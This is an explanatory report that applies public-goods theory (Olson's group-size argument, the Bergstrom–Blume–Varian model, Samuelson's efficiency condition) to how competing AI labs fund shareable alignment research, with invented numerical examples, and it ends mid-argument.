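# How the number and size of AI labs affect voluntary funding of alignment research

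## In what sense is alignment research a public good among competing labs?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to detect when they don't. Much of this research happens at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs compete for customers, staff and computing power, and each decides how much to spend on alignment. When one lab publishes a result, its rivals can use it for free.

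Economists have long studied situations in which several parties use the same thing and each chooses how much to give toward it. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing the amount their members would jointly want. In 1986 Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian modeled mathematically how much each member gives out of a limited budget. Both theories assume that every party can use what any one of them pays for, which is true of only some of AI labs' research.

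### Which results rivals can use

Training methods are the clearest case of one lab's alignment research benefiting its competitors. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano, published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of a system's answers to train it toward the kind they prefer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives RLHF and its descendants as examples of techniques that firms have refined extensively and that remain central to frontier systems. The descendants it cites come from competing labs. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with an AI's judgments against a written list of principles, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Anthropic, founded in 2021, could build on RLHF without having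 paid for the original research.

Evaluations, which test what a system can do or how it behaves, pass between labs in much the same way. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a well-designed test of frontier models is open to everyone once it serves as a public standard, so its builder collects only a fraction of its value. The expense also recurs, because developers have to replace old test items with harder ones as models improve. Labs can also share data. In a section of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) on alignment data as a public good, Anthropic researchers promised to release their human-preference data and regretted that this was not standard practice. They warned that overall safety could fall if alignment became part of a commercial advantage that competitors cannot copy.

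Findings about failures probably spread most easily among labs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points to published examples of faulty reward functions, which rewarded a system for doing the wrong thing. Any developer that trains with rewards can watch for the same mistake, whoever paid for the research that found it.

However, a good deal of safety work benefits only the lab that does it. Trout's example is hallucination, in which language models present invented claims as fact. Customers dislike it, and the firm that solved it would gain a substantial advantage, so competition gives labs a reason to fund the research. Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, take the general point from the economics of product safety: customers who can see how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, and the fear of lawsuits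 and lost reputation also encourages firms to make their products safer.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the difference between shared and private safety investment. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, and the effective amount of safety training behind firm *i*'s product is *k*ᵢ + (*n* + 1)^ρ. The supplier's investment *n* adds to every firm's total, while the firm's private investment *k*ᵢ adds only to its own. The exponent ρ reflects that general data fits a firm's needs less well than the firm's own data. A firm can therefore cut *k*ᵢ when *n* rises.

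In the theory, a contribution is the compute, staff time or money that a lab spends on alignment research whose results other labs can use. One lab's contribution is usually written *g*, and the total *G*. Whether spending counts depends on who can use the results, not on the topic. Work on hallucination counts if the lab publishes a method that works on its rivals' models, but work on even the deepest alignment problems doesn't count if the lab keeps it secret. Figures for safety spending therefore don't show how much a lab contributes. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that monitoring how much compute goes to safety doesn't make any findings public.

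### Free riding and the efficient level

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep others from using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces both features to the economist Paul Samuelson, writing in 1954. A published test for deceptive behavior has both features, because ten labs can run it as easily as one and the lab that published it cannot charge the other nine. The first feature alone is a problem for markets. Since serving another user costs nothing, the right price is zero, and at that price nobody has a commercial reason to supply the good.

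An example with invented numbers illustrates the other terms. Suppose that labs A and B can each use all the alignment research that either pays for. When their total spending is *G* million dollars, one more dollar of research is worth 2 − *G*/100 dollars to each lab. This value starts at about two dollars and falls as the best ideas run out.

A lab's best response is the contribution that leaves it best off, given what the others contribute. Each lab here keeps paying as long as the next dollar of research is worth more than a dollar to it. It stops when 2 − *G*/100 = 1, or *G* = 100. So if B contributes $60 million, A's best response is $40 million.

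A lab free rides when it uses the results of other labs' contributions while giving less than it would if they gave nothing. Without B's contribution, lab A would have paid for the whole $100 million of research. Instead, it pays $40 million and can use all of the research. Free riding need not imply bad faith, and a free rider may still give a great deal.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no lab gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In the example, contributions of $50 million from each lab are an equilibrium, and so are contributions of $70 million and $30 million. There is more than one equilibrium because the example leaves out the labs' budgets, which determine each lab's share in the 1986 model.

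The efficient level is the total at which the labs' combined benefit from one more unit of research equals its cost. Samuelson's condition puts this in symbols for *n* labs:

*B*₁′(*G*) + *B*₂′(*G*) + … + *B*ₙ′(*G*) = *c*

Here *B*ᵢ′(*G*) is the value to lab *i* of one more unit of research, and *c* is the cost of that unit. For A and B the condition is 2 × (2 − *G*/100) = 1, so the efficient total is $150 million. The equilibrium total is only $100 million. At that point another dollar of research would be worth a dollar to each lab, or two dollars in total, but neither lab spends more because each counts only its own benefit.

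"Efficient" here means efficient for the labs, and the sum excludes the harm a misaligned system would do to customers and bystanders. Gan's benchmark likewise maximizes the labs' joint payoff, and Gan notes that it differs from a social optimum because it omits consumers' gains and losses outside the labs. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing harm to third parties for this reason. The total that would be best for everyone is presumably above $150 million, though the example doesn't show how far above.

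### Who calls AI safety a public good, and on what grounds

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the fullest treatment in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organizations. They collect four international documents from 2024 that use the language of public goods. One is a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, which called it necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". The other three apply the idea more widely. The Manhattan Declaration applies it to scientific understanding of AI, a Chinese report released in Shanghai applies it to governance know-how, and a United Nations advisory body applies it to several things, from pooled knowledge to infrastructure.

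A world free of AI catastrophes is a public good in the way a stable climate is, but the tools for achieving it are not necessarily public goods. Blomquist and colleagues say that the tools may be excludable or rivalrous even where the final benefit is neither. For competing labs, the claim that matters is the narrower one that research results are a public good.

They give two reasons for that claim. First, a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but cannot capture the whole benefit, so it is tempted to wait for others to pay. Second, a lab can deny other labs compute, funding and specialist staff, but the knowledge these resources produce tends to spread. Intellectual property may hold back an advance in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) for a time, but they think the advance eventually influences practice across the field, where open preprints and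 open-source code have been the norm. They base this argument on past practice and do not measure how much knowledge passes between labs, or how quickly.

Blomquist and colleagues' most serious doubt concerns what they call the safety-capability paradox: many advances in safety also make systems more capable, or need capable systems to work at all. They think labs can separate some safety work from capabilities fairly cleanly, such as monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident response plans, but they class technical alignment research as tightly coupled with capabilities. A lab that publishes alignment research may therefore give its rivals a better product as well as a safer one. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling safety a shared responsibility could dilute the accountability of the leading developers. Companies that expect to share whatever they discover may also choose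 to do less research, since rivals could free-ride on work they paid for.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that each actor benefits from others' safety investments and would prefer that others bear the cost. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies this argument to training data that makes systems safer, but adds that the temptation to free ride depends on how consumers respond to safety. If customers reward the safer product, a lab has a private reason to pay for the data.

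Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, similarly describes joint early-stage safety research as "essentially a public good." Economists consistently find that the benefits of intangible assets, such as algorithms, spill over to other firms more often than those of other assets, and AI safety research is mostly intangible. Early-stage research spills over most, which is the standard argument for public research grants. It also has a fixed cost that a firm must pay up front, however much it later sells. This can reduce investment even without spillovers, because a firm with a smaller market share has fewer sales over which to recover the cost. Trout sees mandatory insurance as one way to make the labs fund such research together.

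The argument is strongest for exploratory work, and Trout concedes that much safety research only makes marginal improvements to established methods like RLHF. Trout says it is unclear how much exploratory research alignment will need. It may need a lot, because many experts doubt that refinement will be enough for more capable systems, and fields such as interpretability and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities are young. Trout concludes that we "should strongly suspect" an undersupply, and suspicion seems the right level of confidence. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites elsewhere in the article OpenAI's decision to disband its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Both would fit free riding, but they would fit equally well with labs cutting corners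 to win a race, which is the argument Trout uses them for.

### What labs can keep to themselves

Whether a good is public depends partly on what its owner does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls exclusion a problem of technology, not logic: broadcasters cannot charge for a signal that anyone can pick up, but cable companies can limit theirs to paying subscribers. A lab can exclude others more simply, by leaving a method unpublished, describing it without the data needed to reproduce it, or waiting a year to publish it. If a lab withholds research that it could share with outsiders at no cost, economists call that research a club good, like an academic journal behind a subscription.

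Most alignment research probably lies in between. Let *s* be the share of each lab's results that the other can use. Lab A can then use *g*ᴬ + *s* × *g*ᴮ, and its best response is to contribute 100 − *s* × *g*ᴮ. When the two labs behave alike, each contributes 100/(1 + *s*) million dollars.

| Share of results the rival can use | Each lab spends | Both labs together | Research each lab can use |
|---|---|---|---|
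| All (*s* = 1) | $50 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Half (*s* = 0.5) | $67 million | $133 million | $100 million |
| None (*s* = 0) | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |

The top row shows the limiting case of a pure public good. In this example, secrecy doubles the industry's spending without giving either lab more research to use, because each pays separately for research the other could have shared. High spending on alignment alone is therefore poor evidence that labs have overcome free riding.

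The table treats *s* as given, but labs choose it. A lab may keep its safety research secret to protect a competitive edge, while a lab that fears being hurt by a rival's accident wants its rivals to use that research. Trout recalls that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators saw themselves as "hostages of each other", because one company's failure could ruin the reputation of all, and they set up a body to police their own industry.

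The example also assumes that contributions add up. Blomquist and colleagues list two other possibilities. Some goals depend on a single best shot, such as a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), where ten modest efforts may be worth less than one large one. Others depend on the weakest link, as when safety depends on each lab's own conduct. The model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian sums contributions, so it fits the steady accumulation of methods, tests and findings better than it fits either of these cases.

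A search of arXiv found no paper that applies that model to AI labs, and the numerical application in the following sections is original to this report. Existing formal work studies related problems. Tsoy models a shared safety investment, but within a supply chain and for everyday errors rather than catastrophes. Gan models competing labs under a common risk of catastrophe, but they choose how fast to develop while their safety effort stays fixed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed while alignment research advances at a constant rate that neither controls. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also takes the rate of safety learning as given, and leaves the case where players choose their own safety investment to companion work. The closest work may be a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. By Gan's account, it shows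 that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more labs shifts those resources toward speed.

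## What did Olson claim about group size?

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Social scientists in the 1960s often assumed that they would. They expected workers who wanted higher wages to form a union, for example, and firms that wanted a tariff to lobby for one.

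Wheat farmers would all gain from a higher price. But a farmer who holds back part of the harvest loses those sales and barely moves the price, and other farmers get nearly all of any benefit. So each farmer sells as much as is profitable, and the price falls. Paying dues to a farm lobby makes no more sense for an individual farmer, who benefits from any tariff the lobby wins whether or not he pays. Even governments have this problem. Olson observed that no major state in modern history had financed itself from voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' loyalty.

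David Hume made part of this point in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that two neighbors may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people could not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olson wrote the first book-length study of the free rider problem.

### Three claims about larger groups

Readers of Olson often run together three claims:

- Each member gives less in a larger group.
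- A larger group falls further short of the efficient level.
- A larger group gives a lower total in absolute terms.

Olson illustrates the fall in individual giving with a meeting. A sound decision benefits everyone present, but one person's preparation makes less difference when more people attend, so each prepares less. He also states explicitly that "the larger the group, the farther it will fall short" of an optimal amount. His position on the total amount provided is less clear. He writes that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", which could refer either to the total or to the shortfall. But he also expects very large groups to provide nothing unless members have a separate reason to contribute, which implies that the total eventually falls.

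Some of these claims can be true when others are false. If two labs would give $50 million each and ten labs would give $12 million each, the ten labs give much less per lab but more in total, $120 million instead of $100 million. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, report general agreement that members give less in larger groups, and treat the total as the key question. The shortfall from the efficient level can also grow while the total stays the same, because the efficient level may rise when more labs benefit from the same research.

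### How much research one lab will pay for

Olson's formal argument starts with a single member deciding how much of the good to buy. Let *V*(*G*) be the total gain to all the labs from *G* units of alignment research, and *C*(*G*) its cost. Lab *i*'s stake, *F*ᵢ, is the share of the total gain that goes to that lab. A lab that bought all the research itself would come out ahead by *F*ᵢ × *V*(*G*) − *C*(*G*). That amount is largest where

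*F*ᵢ × *V*′(*G*) = *C*′(*G*)

A lab buys research until its share of the group's marginal gain equals the marginal cost. At the efficient level, the group's whole marginal gain equals the marginal cost, or *V*′(*G*) = *C*′(*G*). So a lab that gets a fifth of the gain stops buying when another $1 million of research would still be worth $5 million to the labs together.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the labs' total gain is 100√*G* and that one unit of *G* costs 1, both in millions of dollars. The marginal gain is 50/√*G*, so Olson's condition becomes *F* × 50/√*G* = 1, which gives *G* = 2,500 × *F*². A lab that receives the whole gain (*F* = 1) funds 2,500, which is also the efficient total. With several equal labs, the condition determines only their total, so the table divides it evenly among them.

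| Equal labs | Stake of each | Total funded | Average per lab | Efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 2 | One half | 625 | 312.5 | 2,500 |
| 5 | One fifth | 100 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 10 | One tenth | 25 | 2.5 | 2,500 |

Five labs together fund only 4% of the efficient total. Funding falls this steeply because the gain grows with the square root of *G*, so halving the stake cuts funding to a quarter. If the gain grew with the logarithm of *G* instead, halving the stake would only halve the funding.

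All three claims hold in the table, but they depend on the assumption that the total gain stays the same however many labs there are, so each new lab takes part of the others' shares. In the previous section's example, adding labs doesn't change what research is worth to each one, so together they always fund $100 million. As the number of labs goes from two to ten, the average contribution drops from $50 million to $10 million, and the shortfall grows because the efficient total rises from $150 million to $190 million. The total they fund doesn't fall, because each lab's share of the gain shrinks from a half to a tenth while the total gain grows fivefold.

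Olson discussed this case in a footnote. If one member of a tiny group would gain by paying for a good alone, and millions of people then joined without raising its cost, that member would still pay. Olson considered the exception "empirically trivial" because he assumed that the goods large groups want cost far more than any one member's share of the benefit.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, think Olson had the effect of group size backwards. They say his argument clearly works only for goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people sharing them, such as computer terminals shared by a university department. If a department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50, a researcher who buys one terminal gets a tenth of its use in the small department and a hundredth in the large one. But few shared goods are like this.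 Lobbying for a law costs about the same however many people it will benefit, and when cost doesn't depend on group size, a larger group has more people who might pay it. John Chamberlin had already shown in 1974 that the total amount of a good provided can rise with group size.

Published alignment research also costs the same however many labs use it, so the objection applies to it on the cost side. A new lab's effect on the other labs' gains is less clear. Olson distinguishes exclusive groups, such as firms sharing the sales in a market, from inclusive groups, such as the same firms lobbying for lower taxes. In an exclusive group, one firm's gain is another's loss, while an inclusive group welcomes newcomers. Alignment research has features of both. A new lab can benefit from research that prevents a disaster that would shut down every lab without taking that protection from anyone, but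 if the research brings in customers who would otherwise not trust AI, the labs have to divide those customers among themselves. Even survival is worth less to a lab that has lost half its market to newcomers. Alignment research therefore probably falls between the two examples, and is closer to the table the more a new lab's revenue comes at its rivals' expense.

### When one lab has more to gain

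In the square-root example, suppose three labs have stakes of 50%, 30% and 20%. Acting alone, they would fund 625, 225 and 100 respectively. But once the largest has paid for 625, another $1 million of research is worth only $600,000 to the middle lab and $400,000 to the smallest, so neither adds anything. If the middle lab pays for 225 first, the largest adds 400, and the middle lab then has no reason to keep paying. In the only equilibrium, the lab with the largest stake pays for everything.

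The largest lab pays 625 for research worth 1,250 to it, so its net gain is 625. The middle lab pays nothing and gains 750. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. Total funding is still higher than if the three labs had equal stakes, when they would fund only about 278. For a given number of labs, funding is closer to the efficient level when one lab has much more to gain than the rest.

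Olson doubted that a group's largest member could make the others pay by threatening to cut its own funding, since the member with the largest stake would lose the most by carrying out the threat. The same doubt applies to the largest AI lab.

This extreme result depends on every lab being able to buy research at the same constant price. If research became more expensive for a lab as it did more, perhaps because good researchers were hard to find, the largest lab would stop sooner and the others might find some research worth funding. Olson acknowledged that budgets also matter, because a member that has already spent heavily will value its remaining money more, while members that got the good for free have more left to spend on it. He expected this to keep the largest member from bearing the whole cost. He and Richard Zeckhauser soon applied a fuller version of the argument to military alliances.

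### When nobody pays, or somebody must organize

In the square-root example, every lab would fund some research on its own, however small its stake, because the first dollars of research are worth a great deal and there is no start-up cost. Olson thought that nearly all collective goods have a substantial initial cost, and he cared more about whether a group would provide anything than about how much. A lab will pay alone only if its share of the total gain exceeds the total cost, or *F*ᵢ > *C*/*V*.

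Suppose the research needs a test facility that costs $150 million to set up. A lab that gets a fifth of the gain would still want 100 units of research, worth $200 million to it, but the total cost is now $250 million, so it would lose money by funding the research alone. Two such labs could split the cost at $125 million each, and each would gain $75 million. A lab would need about a quarter of the gain to fund the research alone.

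Olson's classification of groups follows from this. A group is privileged if at least one member would gain by paying the full cost itself. It is intermediate if no member would, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether any one of them is paying. It is latent if it is so large that no one's contribution noticeably affects anyone else.

A privileged group will probably get some of the collective good without any agreement. An intermediate group may or may not. If one of its members stops contributing, the others may notice and stop too, and the fear of that can keep everyone contributing. In a latent group, nobody reacts to what one member does, so this fear doesn't keep members contributing. Olson thought that even unselfish people would not contribute to a latent group's goal, because their sacrifice would have no perceptible effect. He compared such a sacrifice to trying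 to hold back a flood with a pail.

Whether members notice a contribution depends on information as well as group size, and a group can publicize who has paid, so it is hard to say in advance how large a latent group has to be. Oliver and Marwell observe that if a large group is defined as one in which no contribution is noticeable, the claim that large groups fail is nearly true by definition. Olson saw this risk, and he treated it as an empirical question whether the goods that large groups want cost more than any one member's share of the benefit.

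Any group that can't rely on a single payer also has to pay for organizing. Members have to find each other, bargain over who pays what, and perhaps hire staff. Olson expected the total cost of organizing to rise with group size, even if the cost per member fell. A group has to cover a minimum amount of this cost before it gets any of the good, so it acts like a start-up cost that is higher for larger groups.

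### Selective incentives

Many large organizations do exist, and Olson explained them by what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Unions, for example, can make membership a condition of employment. The American Medical Association had great political power, but Olson argued that its lobbying was a by-product of other services, which were largely why doctors joined. Medical societies helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits, and the association published technical journals that doctors needed.

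Among labs, a selective incentive might be access to a shared collection of dangerous-capability tests, open only to labs that had added tests of their own. The group must be able to withhold the benefit from labs that don't contribute. Greater safety for everyone doesn't qualify, because a lab that gave nothing would be safer too. Customers who prefer safe products don't necessarily provide a selective incentive either, because they reward a lab for having a safe product even if it used its rivals' methods to build it. To encourage contributions, customers would have to know and care which lab did the research.

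Social pressure can also work as a selective incentive, because a group can shun one member and honor another. Olson expected it to matter mainly where people know each other personally. That could apply to the researchers and executives of a few labs, though it is unclear how much weight a company gives to their reputations.

### What kind of group the frontier labs are

The closest parallel to AI labs in Olson's book is an industry with few firms. He cites figures for 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He concludes that most industries are small enough to organize a lobby voluntarily, while consumers and taxpayers are not. The trade associations also sold their members services, such as credit references on customers, so some firms may have joined for those. The figures suggest that a few firms can organize, but they don't show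 how close such firms come to the efficient level.

In *collective action* (2008), an entry for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Olson was more hopeful about the smallest groups. Two large firms would have an incentive to keep bargaining until they reached the best outcome for both. In a group of ten identical members, each would get only a tenth of the benefit of acting, so its incentive would be weaker. A handful of frontier labs falls between these cases.

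The labs are a privileged group if at least one of them gains enough from a piece of research to pay for all of it. This is quite likely for cheap work, such as a new test for deceptive behavior or a report of a training failure. Anthropic and OpenAI each developed alignment methods, but those methods also improved the products they sell, so they are weak evidence that either lab would pay for research with no commercial use. Oliver and Marwell give a reason to expect larger groups to be privileged more often. If one person in a hundred would pay for a good alone, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and a group of 100 has a chance of about 60%. By the same logic, another developer might be the one that cares enough to pay, provided that its arrival doesn't reduce the other labs' stakes too much. But a privileged group can still be badly underfunded, as with the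 five equal labs in the table, each of which would pay for the whole 100 alone.

The labs are an intermediate group for research that is too expensive for any one of them to fund alone, such as a large shared facility or a long program with no prospect of a product, provided they would notice and care if one of them stopped paying. Labs can easily see what their rivals publish, but it's much harder to see a result that a rival kept secret or a project that it canceled, so free riding is less visible than giving.

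Five labs probably aren't a latent group while each produces a noticeable share of the published research. That would change if hundreds of developers could build frontier systems, or if the labs paid into a common fund that didn't reveal who had given what. With such a fund, the group would be latent at any size, because nobody would know when a lab had stopped paying.

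## How does the Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model determine what each lab gives?

In *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), Bergstrom, Blume and Varian built their model around budgets, which Olson had left out of his formal argument. Each contributor divides a limited budget between the public good and everything else it wants. The model was designed with people in mind, but the contributors can also be labs.

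### A lab with a budget

Lab *i* has resources *w*ᵢ. It gives *g*ᵢ to alignment research that every lab can use and spends the remaining *x*ᵢ on everything else, such as training larger models and serving customers:

*x*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ

Each lab wants more of *x*ᵢ and more total research *G*, and doesn't care who paid for the research. A unit of research costs every lab the same, *G* is the sum of the labs' contributions, and all the labs choose how much to contribute at the same time.

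Now add the other labs' contributions, *G*₋ᵢ, to both sides:

*x*ᵢ + *G* = *w*ᵢ + *G*₋ᵢ

Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, call the right-hand side the player's "full income". A lab with 50 units of its own whose rivals give 10 can choose any division that a lab with 60 units and no rivals could choose, except those with less than 10 units of research, because it can't turn its rivals' published results back into chips or salaries.

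The model also assumes that both goods are normal, which means that a lab with more to spend wants more of each. If a rival gives one more unit, the lab's full income rises by one. The lab spends part of this gain on its own products, so it cuts its contribution, but by less than one unit because it also wants more research.

For example, a lab that has 50 units and always wants a fifth of its full income to go to alignment gives 10 units when it is alone. If a rival gives 10, the lab's full income rises to 60. It then wants 12 units of research in total, so it adds only 2, which is 8 fewer than it would give alone.

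In the first section's example the displacement was complete, so the labs could split the bill in many ways. Partial displacement removes this freedom.

### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

With ten labs, working out each lab's response to every combination of the other nine contributions would be tedious. Cornes and Hartley start from the total amount of research instead. For any given total, there is exactly one amount that a particular lab would choose to replace in full if it were taken away. The lab's replacement function, as Cornes and Hartley call it, gives this amount for each total.

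The amount a lab gives falls as the total rises. Because alignment research and everything else the lab buys are both normal goods, a lab that is content with a higher total of research also spends more on everything else, so it has less left to give. The table shows this for two labs that each have 50 units and want a fifth of their full income to go to alignment.

| If the total were | Each lab would give | Both would give |
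|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 11 | 6 | 12 |
| 11.1 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 12.5 | 0 | 0 |

To check the second row, suppose the total is 11 and a lab gives 6 of it. Others give the remaining 5, so the lab's full income is 55, and a fifth of that is 11.

In a Nash equilibrium, the labs' replacement amounts must add up to the total. At a total of 11, the labs would give 12 between them, and at a total of 12, they would give only 4. The last column falls continuously as the first rises, so the two are equal at only one point, about 11.1. The same argument works for any number of labs, however much they differ in size or concern for alignment, because each lab's replacement amount falls as the total rises, and so the sum of these amounts falls too.

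Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved in 1986 that there is only one equilibrium, with one total and one set of contributors. Two readers, Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser, later told them that the theorem was right but the proof was wrong. *Uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1992) describes the old proof as "unduly opaque rather than wrong" and gives a clearer one that takes less than two pages.

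The uniqueness of the equilibrium depends on normality. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley 1996) draws the case of two contributors and shows that several equilibria can exist if the public good is inferior, which means that a richer contributor wants less of it. Alignment research could be inferior for a lab that sells itself on safety while it is small and stops doing so once it has a large market, though this seems an unlikely pattern for most labs. The model gives a definite answer about how a change, such as the arrival of a sixth lab, affects funding only if there is one equilibrium before the change and one after it.

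### Solving for the amounts

Economists call preferences of the fixed-share kind Cobb–Douglas. In symbols, lab *i*'s utility is *x*ᵢ¹⁻ᵃ × *G*ᵃ, where *a* is the share of full income that the lab wants to go to alignment. A contributor therefore chooses

*G* = *a*(*w*ᵢ + *G*₋ᵢ) and *x*ᵢ = (1 − *a*)(*w*ᵢ + *G*₋ᵢ)

Dividing one equation by the other gives *x*ᵢ = *G*(1 − *a*)/*a*. Since a lab gives whatever it doesn't spend on other things, its contribution is

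*g*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *G*(1 − *a*)/*a*

If this comes out negative, the lab gives nothing. Now add up the contributions of the *c* labs that do give, whose resources come to *W* in total:

*G* = *W* − *cG*(1 − *a*)/*a*

and therefore

*G* = *aW* / (*a* + *c*(1 − *a*))

Only the contributors' combined resources appear in the formula, not how they are divided, which is the result known as neutrality.

For two labs with 50 units each and *a* = 0.2, the formula gives a total of 20/1.8, or 11.1 units, so each lab contributes 5.6.

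By Samuelson's condition, the level of research is efficient when the amounts of other spending that each lab would give up for one more unit of research add up to 1, the cost of that unit. With these preferences, lab *i* would give up (*a*/(1 − *a*)) × *x*ᵢ/*G* units. When every lab is a contributor, the efficient level is *G* = *aW*, or 20 units here, which is also what a single lab with all 100 units would choose.

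Both labs would be better off if each gave 10. But a lab that expected its rival to give 10 would do best by giving 2.

These two labs spend 11% of their resources on shared alignment research, so an outsider looking at their accounts might conclude that they care about it half as much as they actually do. If their combined resources rose by 10 units, alignment funding would rise by only 1.1, because each lab partly offsets the other's increase in giving.

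The value of *a* is invented, but with two equal labs it has little effect on the proportional shortfall. Equilibrium funding is 1/(*a* + *c*(1 − *a*)) of the efficient level, or 56% when *a* is 0.2 and 51% when *a* is 0.05.

A small difference in *a* between labs can produce a much larger difference in how much they give. If lab A wants 20% of its full income to go to alignment and lab B wants 22%, A gives 3.2 units and B gives 8.5. Their total is 11.7, compared with 11.1 if both wanted 20%. B gives almost three times as much as A despite caring only slightly more about alignment, so the ratio of their contributions is a poor measure of how much more B cares.

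### If one lab moves first or works more cheaply

Assuming that labs choose at the same time gives a higher total than if one lab could commit first. Suppose that lab A could announce before B decides that it will give nothing, and that B believed the announcement. B would then give 10, the amount it would give alone. A would keep all 50 units for other uses instead of 44.4, and would lose only 1.1 units of research. At *a* = 0.2, this leaves A better off, and no other opening contribution would serve it better. A lab that commits its budget to products early may therefore shift the cost of research to a rival that is still deciding, although few such commitments are irreversible.

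Labs also differ in how cheaply they can do the research, and a lab whose costs fall can end up worse off. Cornes and Hartley work through examples in which each contributor wants half of its full income to go to the public good. With four identical labs, each spends 20% of its budget on research. If one lab's cost per unit then falls by a quarter, it spends 35% of its budget on research, while the other three cut their spending to about 13%. Total research rises by about 8%, but the more efficient lab is worse off than before because the others contribute less.

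So a lab might have a reason not to become especially good at alignment research. This is less of a concern if rivals can copy the cheaper method. When the labs are identical and their costs fall equally, they all gain and the total rises.

### Labs are firms, not consumers

A consumer has to decide how to divide an income, but in the standard theory a firm doesn't. The economist Jon Gruber tells his MIT students that producer theory has no fixed income, because what a firm earns and spends depends on how much it decides to produce. If a project will return more than its cost, a firm with good credit can borrow the money for it instead of taking the money from another project.

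Let π(*x*) be what a lab earns from its other spending, and *B*(*G*) the value to it of alignment research. A lab that can raise any amount of capital at a constant cost, counted here as 1 per unit, keeps spending in each area until the next unit returns exactly 1:

π′(*x*) = 1 and *B*′(*G*) = 1

The second condition sets the lab's preferred total of alignment research, and the lab's wealth doesn't appear in it. If the lab became twice as rich, it would want the same total as before. In economists' terms, there is no income effect.

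Without an income effect, a lab cuts its own contribution by a dollar for every dollar a rival gives. The model then approaches Olson's case, where the only contributor is the lab that wants the highest total funding.

The collapse is a matter of degree. In the two-lab table, a lab would fund 10 units alone and stops giving when the total reaches 12.5. Two contributors can share the cost only because these figures differ. The figures are equal for a lab with free access to capital, and nearly equal for a lab with a fixed budget that wants little alignment research. If *a* is 0.02, a lab with 50 units would fund 1 unit alone and stop giving at 1.02. The budget model's predictions differ clearly from those of Olson's model only if labs want to spend a substantial share of their resources on alignment.

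*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a recent paper on AI races, treats labs as self-interested, profit-maximizing firms. It gives development no direct cost, so its labs never have to choose between safety and something else they could buy. The finances of at least one lab fit the assumption of plentiful capital. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering and found that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. So if Anthropic declines to fund an alignment project that needs only money, the reason is not a shortage of money.

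### When a lab's resources do run out

In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company's success depends on getting enough compute, against intense competition. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

A lab's computing power is largely fixed in the short run, because data centers take a long time to build and an experiment planned for next month has to run on chips the lab already has. Large spending alone wouldn't prove that a lab has a fixed budget. If the lab could buy as much computing power as it liked at the going price, compute would be one more cost, and the profit-maximizing argument would still apply.

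Gan builds this limit into a model of competing labs. Each lab's installed compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the lab does. The lab divides this compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so compute used for safety is not available for the other two. In the baseline scenario, Gan assumes that a lab at full speed puts half of its compute into capabilities and 5% into safety, but these figures are not measurements of any lab.

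A fixed stock of compute is enough to make a profit-maximizing lab behave like a consumer. Such a lab divides *w*ᵢ so that the last unit is worth the same in both uses:

π′(*w*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ) = *B*′(*G*)

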